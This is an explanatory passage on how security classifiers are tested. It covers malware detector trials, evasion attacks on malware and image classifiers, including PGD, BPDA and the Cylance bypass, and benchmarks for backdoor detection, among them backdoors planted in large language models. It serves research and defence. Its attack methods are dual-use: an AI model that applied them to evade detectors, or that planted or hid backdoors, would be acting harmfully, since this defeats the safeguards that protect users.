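File types partly explain the low overall figures. Product 1 detected nothing among the malicious web pages, PDFs, images or text files, and nearly half the malware was not a Windows program. Its 44.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how well it recognises the malicious programs it was apparently built to find.

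At least 98.9% of each detector's warnings were correct, but the test files were split evenly between harmless and malicious, which breaks TESSERACT's third rule. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a computer encounters 50,000 files a year, of which 1.16% are malicious. Product 1 wrongly flagged about 0.39% of harmless files. In a year it would give about 190 false warnings and 260 correct ones, so the share of its warnings that are correct would drop from 99% to about 57%.

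The researchers did use the realistic share when they ranked the six products installed on the computer itself by estimated yearly cost. The second signature product ranked first, assuming that any attack costs at most $1,000. If 1% of malware is new and each new attack can cost about $35,500, the learned products start to overtake it. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about how common and how costly new attacks will be.

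The trial's machines also had no internet connection, which disabled cloud services and may have stopped some malware from working. The researchers did not check the labels or confirm that the malware ran properly. They also agreed not to name the products, so buyers cannot use the results to choose one. These limits make it hard to compare the trial with commercial tests such as AV-Test's from April 2022, which gave an industry average of 99.8% on new malware.

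### Changing a program without breaking it

The new programs in these tests were not designed to defeat any particular classifier. Pendlebury and colleagues describe a deliberate attack as a worst case of concept drift, in which the attacker chooses the most damaging change.

Such an attack is harder to carry out on software than on images. An attacker can apply a harmful change directly to an image's pixels, and the result is still an image. A malware classifier works on features extracted from a file, and an attacker usually cannot turn an altered list of features back into a program. Deleting a suspicious function call may stop the malware from working, and adding a harmless feature means adding real code, which brings other features with it.

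Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four things to specify about any such attack:

- which changes the attacker can make to the actual file;
- what behaviour must stay the same, and which tests confirm it;
- how the result will look believable to a person who inspects it;
- which simple clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, it must survive.

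These conditions replace the limit on the size of the change that researchers use for images.

The researchers then attacked DREBIN and a version hardened against evasion, with full knowledge of both. Their tool copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, in places where it would never run. This typically took a few minutes per app, and every altered app evaded the classifier, excluding apps on which the software crashed. The researchers confirmed only that the altered apps installed and started. Since the added code never ran, it would not have changed anything that a product monitoring the app's behaviour could detect.

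The hardened version forced the attacker to make more changes but did not stop the attack. It also detected fewer of the unaltered malicious test apps, 69% compared with 90% for the original.

This study used a random split, although several of its authors had worked on TESSERACT. They wanted to be sure that the attack caused the errors, not drift as the malware aged. A random split overestimates how well a classifier will do in use, but it suits an experiment on deliberate evasion.

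### The change that misled Cylance's classifier

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed an easy way to evade Cylance's commercial malware classifier. Skylight's researchers found that the product was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. When they added text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the product often classified the file as harmless. According to their summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

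SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted software, perhaps to prevent false positives. Text at the end of a file does not normally affect how a program runs, so the attacker did not have to solve the problem that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. The result resembled a backdoor triggered by the game's text, except that nobody had planted it on purpose.

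Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". It told CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, that the method had worked on 50% of files in Cylance's own tests. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate, because the method did not require rewriting the malware.

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without telling Cylance first. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the method worked. A large collection of ordinary malware would probably not have exposed the flaw, because few criminals had any reason to add text from that game.

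### Likely attackers or the worst case

Skylight's researchers showed what a capable attacker could do, but this doesn't prove that criminals would do it. Researchers disagree about how much weight a test should give to attacks nobody has yet seen in use.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most work on adversarial examples had little to do with real security. They could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed a change too small for anyone to notice. For example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, so a defence that resists small changes but makes more errors on ordinary inputs is easier to beat this way.

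*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made an economic case for testing likely attacks, arguing that criminals choose the cheapest method that works and companies spend their limited money on the threats they face. Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at Sophos, said that the expensive part was building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not finding a change that fools a classifier.

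In a conference presentation of the work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) said they had found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) from July 2022 that a company's classifier had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the few they studied closely used decades-old tricks.

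This evidence could miss the most successful attacks. The company's experts reviewed pages on which the classifier was uncertain, so nobody would review a page that an attack had made the classifier confident was harmless. The researchers answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In 2026 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited the lack of any confirmed case against systems that detect network intrusions.

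Computing gradients is also only one way to search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can try random changes and keep the best one. The contestants in Race to Zero also worked by trial and error. So a classifier has to withstand repeated trial and error even if no criminal ever computes a gradient.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, proposed weighing ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attacks occur. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to choose between models if the choice doesn't affect the share of attacks.

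In security, the share of attacks that use each method depends on the defence. Suppose 95% of last year's attacks used an old method, which a product stops 99% of the time, and 5% used a new one, which it stops 10% of the time. The product stopped 94.6% of attacks overall. If attackers notice and half of all attacks use the new method, that average falls to 54.5%, and if they all do, it falls to 10%. The average falls even though the product hasn't changed, because the original figure was based on the mix of attacks before attackers had a reason to switch methods.

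Gilmer and colleagues make the same point by considering whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The defender can collect examples and train on them if the attacker must commit to a method first. But when the attacker designs each input after seeing the model, there is no fixed set of attacks to sample from and average over.

Whether attackers switch depends on the money and effort required. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of the 88 research papers they surveyed estimated the monetary cost of attacks or defences, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Counting only attempts makes the winning team's attack look easier, even though it may have taken far more work.

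In *A short history of Malware Research*, Balzarotti asks whether a test should consider how easy a detector is to evade, and how to define "easy". He concludes that the field still does not know how to test and compare malware detectors properly. Testers could start by reporting the effort needed to find the first successful attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it. Skylight's researchers had to study Cylance's product closely to find their attack, but anyone who learned of it could repeat it by adding text to a file.

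## Adaptive attacks and fixed attack suites for image classifiers, 2017–2026

Researchers who test image classifiers usually have a complete copy of the model, so they can search for weaknesses far more efficiently than malware authors who work by trial and error. Their standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works on any classifier with usable gradients. Since 2017 many researchers have proposed defences that stopped PGD without making the model much more robust.

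### Projected gradient descent

PGD searches for the altered image on which the model does worst. It scores each image with a loss function, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99 and 2.3 if p is 0.10. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises.

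With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, and check whether the model gives the wrong label.

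In symbols, each round is:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k rounds, y is the correct label, L is the loss, and Proj carries out step 4. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the limit is 0.031, the step is 0.010, and brightening it always raises the loss. The pixel moves to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, then stops at 0.531.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker can use a single gradient to decide which way to change each one.

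PGD is also the basis of the defence that has held up best, adversarial training. In the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed, the developer runs PGD on the training images and trains the model to classify the altered copies correctly:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the worst change δ, and the outer minimization is ordinary training of the model's parameters θ.

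### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8/255 moves many pixels to a different level, so images that fool the model can still exist.

Athalye and colleagues called this effect an obfuscated gradient and described three causes. Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs between runs. A third group uses a computation so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

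For operations such as rounding, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). He runs the image through the real defence to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, then:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked much less well, or not at all, if they also left the defence out when computing the output.

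Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over n runs of the defence, a method known as Expectation over Transformation:

g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(fᵢ(x), y)

where fᵢ is the model with the ith random draw. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used both methods on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone left one version with 35% robust accuracy. Averaging over 40 random draws at each step cut that to 15%.

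For very long computations, the attacker can restrict the search to inputs that the computation would leave unchanged, and so skip it.

A gradient can also vanish because the model is too confident. Let zᵢ be the model's score for class i and pᵢ the probability it gives that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes

If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every term is zero. A developer can cause this just by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Croce and Hein avoid the problem with a loss that depends on the ratio of gaps between scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

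DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the DLR is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.4 but makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, an improved version of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a variant of the DLR loss.

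Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a gradient is misleading. For example, an attack that ignores gradients may do better than one that uses them, or raising the limit on changes to the image may not help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found such a sign in a defence based on error-correcting codes, whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right across ten equally common classes. The designers had presented the result as evidence that they were not hiding the gradient, but a numerically unstable series of logarithms had caused it.

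### Three audits of published defences

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks at that time, but about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020.

In their 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge. They left out two with mathematical guarantees and tested the other nine, each under its designers' own threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, which the researchers counted as a partial break. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues'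 model, kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether testing had improved enough to make newer results reliable. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to cover a range of ideas. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks on ten of them. The new attacks lowered the measured robustness of all thirteen, and their designers confirmed the results for twelve. The table shows results for five of the defences on CIFAR-10.

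| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deliberately varied models | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped PGD after ten steps |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerical errors hid the gradient |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
| Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed attacks, not gradients |
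| Detectors trained against attacks (one version) | 55% | 37% | Used a loss that could rise without fooling the model |

The limit was 0.01 for the ensemble and about 0.031 for the others, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers did not choose the thirteen defences at random, so the results also don't show what share of all published defences would fail. They do show that reviewers at good conferences could not tell from a paper whether its authors had attacked their own defence properly.

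Tramèr and colleagues cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 0%, mostly by running a well-known attack for longer with better settings. They began with the designers' own attack and made its steps three times larger, which cut accuracy to 26%. Taking 50 steps lowered accuracy to 20%, and taking 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which lowered accuracy to 5% and, after a few repeats, to 0%.

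### How the attack on k-Winners-Take-All worked

Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately hid the gradient. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.52, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third number to 0.53, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.53 and 0. Across a whole network, such jumps make the gradient useless beyond a very small distance from the original image.

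The designers claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. They had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and tries them on the real model. They considered it the strongest attack available to someone who can't use the real model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

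They began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the model's scores along a line away from an image. Even within 0.1% of the pixel range, the plot had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it and gave no information about the next jump.

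The researchers therefore estimated the average slope over a much wider area. At each step they made 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, with a typical change of 8/255 per pixel value, and used the model's results on all of them to choose a direction. The attack ran for 100 steps and used two million copies per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

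Adversarial training alone gives a network of the same design more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding the defence made the network much less robust. A likely reason is that adversarial training relies on an attack to find the model's mistakes, and the hidden gradient obstructed that attack too.

Averaging over random copies was already a known technique. The hard part was working out that it was needed against this defence. The researchers did this by reading the designers' paper, watching an attack fail and plotting the scores.

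### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on this kind of skill. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow published advice on testing could overestimate their own defences. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a version of the DLR loss, aiming at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
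- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 attempts.

The first two attacks start with steps twice as large as the limit. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving, then resume from the best image so far. The tester doesn't have to choose any settings.

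Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, the resulting robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the model's designers had used far more computing to run PGD from 180 starting points.

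The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, always coming within 12 points of the best result. The cross-entropy attack left one model with 89.48% accuracy, while other attacks in the suite reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack as the standard test for a public leaderboard. An earlier website, RobustML, had listed designers' claims and relied on outsiders to submit attacks against them, but too few did. RobustBench gives every eligible model at least a basic test, even if nobody submits an attack against it.

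A new entry needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained model so that the organisers can run AutoAttack on it. Designers can temporarily list their own result, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it. The limits on changes to an image are fixed at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

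- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- models with random components, which can give different answers for the same image;
- models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image.

Croce and colleagues argued that such features often obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test for them was reliable. According to the project's documentation on PyPI, a repository of Python software, this criticism does not apply to defences with provable guarantees. The organisers restricted entries to keep the scores reliable. They acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift the restrictions if a reliable test appeared.

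The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks. One column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and another gives the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved. Anyone can submit a stronger attack. AutoAttack displays a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, since this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

The organisers added the warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All model. Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten further points, to 18.50%. When they repeated Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Accuracy under the standard test was therefore more than twice the accuracy under a simple adaptive attack.

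*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that AutoAttack's perturbations at the 8/255 limit are unrealistically strong, and that even simple detectors can spot nearly all of the perturbed images. Such easy detection would matter if real attackers used AutoAttack unchanged, but an attacker who knows about a detector can avoid the features it relies on.

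Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a detector that looked for unusual scores. It could catch ordinary PGD images because they made the model too confident in the wrong answer. The researchers instead altered each image until the model's scores matched those for a genuine image from another class. This cut the detection rate from the 71.4% the designers had claimed to at most 17%, and a further refinement cut it to zero, below the detector's false-positive rate. A high detection rate on AutoAttack's images is therefore weak evidence of security, just as a high detection rate on old viruses is weak evidence that a scanner will stop new ones.

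### Defences that optimise at test time

RobustBench's third exclusion covers defences intended to overcome the limits of fixed models. Some "purify" each image before classifying it, and others adjust the model to suit the image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed attacks on nine of these defences. They also tested the underlying models alone to see what the extra computation added.

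All nine were between 5 and 52 percentage points less robust than their designers had reported. The table gives five examples for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

| Lead designer | Computing time compared with the underlying model | Reported | Retested | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 2 times | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alfarra | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Mao | 407 times | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
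| Shi | 518 times | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Yoon | 176 times | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust model slightly worse. Yoon's defence, which adds a purification step, improved a model that had no robustness of its own. However, Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without a purification step.

Kang's team had run AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested the resulting images on the defended one, which gave a misleading result. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a model, and the underlying model was fairly robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that raised the loss as far as possible, whether or not they fooled the underlying model. The defended model's measured accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

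This audit supports RobustBench's decision to exclude such defences from an automatic ranking. It doesn't show that optimising at test time can never work, and Croce and colleagues still considered the idea promising. The exclusion also prevents a designer with a good defence of this kind from using the leaderboard to prove it.

### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 99 entries. The top model had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best entry from March 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy. Many of the leading models use adversarial training with very large amounts of synthetic data, and the top one used 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary model on the list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The best score on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was much lower, at 42.66%.

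The newest papers on either leaderboard dated from 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as 31 March that year. The leaderboards were still available but apparently no longer up to date, so the lack of new entries doesn't prove that nobody has built a better defence since 2024.

For 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, some other attack has given a lower score than AutoAttack. In 12 cases the designers found the lower score themselves, and it was less than half a point below AutoAttack's. The other four differences were 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points. The largest was for the k-Winners-Take-All model. The other three were for models that combine an existing robust model with an extra component. A similar overestimate on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard was also for a model of this kind.

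| Extra component | Existing model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE layer, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement but a better attack showed a loss. MeanSparse, which developers add to a model after training, would have been first on both leaderboards if the organisers had ranked models by AutoAttack alone. Testers exposed the problem by combining AutoAttack's own PGD with BPDA, a method published in 2018. The smaller losses may not be real, because the models with MeanSparse probably received a more carefully chosen attack than those without it, but the apparent gains clearly came from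 the test.

AutoAttack's warning flagged the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All models but not MeanSparse. For the other 83 entries, the leaderboard shows no result below AutoAttack's. AutoAttack may be accurate for most of them, since many are plain adversarially trained models, or nobody may have submitted a serious attack. The leaderboard does not record how hard anyone has tried to break each model, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

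### Comparable scores and hand-built attacks

A fixed suite makes scores comparable. Every CIFAR-10 model on the main leaderboard faces the same four attacks at nearly the same perturbation limit, and the organisers can check the results. If each team had chosen its own attacks, the rise in robust accuracy from 44.04% for the 2018 model to 73.71% might only have reflected less thorough attacks by later teams. The suite also takes little enough computation to run on every entry, and it has exposed many defences that hardly worked. Like the WildList, it is more useful for ruling out bad defences than for ranking good ones.

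AutoAttack calculates new images for every model, so a designer has no fixed set to memorise, whereas antivirus vendors could write signatures for the WildList's files. But AutoAttack's search method stays the same, which leaves a risk that Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

A designer can do this without meaning to. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a model, all with a true robust accuracy of 70%, and AutoAttack overestimates each by a random amount between 0 and 3 points. The average score will be 71.5%, but the best of the ten will on average score about 72.7%. If the team publishes only that version, its apparent progress will come from choosing the one that AutoAttack overestimates most. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the first and third models are only 2.12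 points apart, so errors of this size could change the order.

Attacks can also become too specialised. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that researchers had tried so many attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model that the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. They published a collection of more than 80 models partly so that people would test new attacks on more of them.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that designers should concentrate on adaptive attacks and treat standard ones as a sanity check. They wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because a person has to find each defence's weakest part and choose an attack to suit it. Their evidence was that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defences and had only partly broken two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also couldn't be applied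 directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject suspicious images.

This evidence shows that AutoAttack was not enough, but it doesn't prove that no automatic method could be. Hand-built attacks also didn't always leave lower accuracy than automatic ones. Against ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein's automatic attack for randomised models left 26.3% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack left 32%. Without adversarial training, the automatic attack left 18.2% and the hand-built one left 15%. The two teams may have tested different versions of ME-Net, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is stronger.

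In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues distinguished inventing a new way round a defence from finding the best settings for a known attack. They automated the second task with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for attackers who see only the model's final answers. They considered the first task "intractable to automate yet", though AI agents that can write attacks could change that.

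The original evaluation of the ensemble in Tramèr and colleagues' audit failed mostly because the designers had chosen poor attack settings, and an automatic search could have found better ones. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All depended on a person working out why PGD was failing. A leaderboard can standardise the search for settings and run it on every entry, then pay for expert analysis of the few models at the top, where an error of two points changes the ranking. It would also need to publish how long the attackers spent on each model, because a score that has survived a month of expert attack is much better evidence of robustness than the same score from AutoAttack alone.

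## Benchmarks for hidden backdoors in models, 2019–2026

AutoAttack can search for adversarial examples because the limit on changes to the image defines where to look, but a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. Testers also can't collect backdoored models the way antivirus laboratories collect malware, because researchers have found hardly any in real use. Organisers of backdoor benchmarks therefore plant the backdoors themselves, and a detector's score depends heavily on which kinds they plant.

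### What a backdoor test set contains

Most test sets are collections of trained models, some clean and some with a backdoor. The detector gives each model a score, with higher scores for more suspicious models. Other test sets contain training data with a few poisoned samples, which the defence has to find. In a removal test, the defender receives a model and has to stop the trigger working without making the model much worse on ordinary inputs.

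Organisers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Test sets often contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones, but backdoored models are probably much rarer on a download site. As with malware detectors, a detector with a high AUC can therefore still raise mostly false alarms in practice.

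### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse, a 2019 backdoor detector for image classifiers, for comparison. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that the detector assumes a backdoor creates a shortcut. A small patch can move any image into the attacker's chosen class, while moving images into other classes takes a larger change. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that works for each class and checks whether one is much smaller than the rest.

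The patch has a pattern Δ, which holds its colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the detector uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise:

average over x of [cross-entropy(f(x′), t)] + λ · Σ|mᵢ|

The cross-entropy is low when the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The other term is the total size of the mask, weighted by λ. Without this term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture from class t. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets λ to 0.02 and adds a small term that favours smooth masks. Its search runs for up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the model's average confidence in class t reaches 99%.

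The detector then calculates an anomaly index for the smallest mask:

index = |smallest mask − median mask| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed.

Suppose the search finds masks of size 25, 88, 92, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 108 and 110 for ten classes. The median is 99 and the MAD is 6, which becomes 8.9 when multiplied by the standard constant 1.4826. The index for the smallest mask is therefore (99 − 25) / 8.9 = 8.3, which is above the usual threshold of 2, so the detector reports a backdoor. If the attacker had used a more complicated trigger and the smallest mask had been 85, the index would have been 14 / 8.9 = 1.6, and the model would have passed.

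According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), an index above 2 means a backdoor with 95% confidence. This overstates the confidence, because the detector picks the most extreme of several classes. If mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median, so at least one of ten classes would do so in about 21% of clean models.

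*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search sometimes finds a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such patch looked like an aeroplane and made the model output "airplane". The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

### Libraries of published attacks

Early papers on backdoors used different models, datasets and amounts of poisoned data, which made their results hard to compare. *TrojanZoo* (2020) was the first platform for running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. *BackdoorBench* (2024) is larger, with 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using four model designs, four datasets and five proportions of poisoned data. It also provides the code, a leaderboard and the models.

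*BackdoorLLM* (2024) extended backdoor benchmarking to large language models. It covers attacks that poison training data, change a model's parameters directly, manipulate its internal state, or target its step-by-step reasoning, and it compares seven defences. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) focuses on attacks that need little or no retraining.

In all these libraries, researchers make the backdoors by running published attack code, so designers of detectors can study every attack in advance, much as vendors could study the WildList. Memorising the answers is harder than it was with the WildList, because anyone can run the code again with a new trigger, but a new trigger from a familiar attack may still leave familiar traces in the model. These libraries can be used to test whether a detector copes with known methods and to check its designer's claims, but they reveal little about how it would perform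 against an attacker who studied it first.

### TrojAI's held-back models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and began it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds, each with its own task and new models. NIST and other test teams made the backdoors, and research teams wrote the detectors.

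The organisers usually divided each round's models into three sets. They published the training set with labels and kept the test set at NIST for a leaderboard. NIST accepted submissions about every 12 hours, so teams could tune their detectors to the test set, and the organisers kept a third, holdout set to check for this. NIST ran each detector on a virtual machine without a network connection, so the detector, unlike a cloud-connected antivirus product, couldn't send its designers information about what it was tested on.

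The organisers made 19,264 models for these sets over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors. The table shows the best AUC in each of eight rounds for methods that Reese and colleagues class as trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse uses.

| Round | Type of model | Training models | Test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
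| February 2021 | Image classifier | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifier | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| September 2022 | Image classifier | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifier | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language model | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

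These scores don't show a steady improvement or decline, because each round posed a new problem. The perfect score in April 2024 could also be partly luck, since a detector that classified each model correctly 90% of the time would have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right.

The labelled training models made the early rounds easier than detecting backdoors in practice. A team could learn what the organisers' backdoors looked like from 1,000 examples, whereas a company that downloads a suspicious model has no labelled examples from the same attacker. Partly for this reason, the organisers reduced the training sets, in some cases to one clean and one backdoored model.

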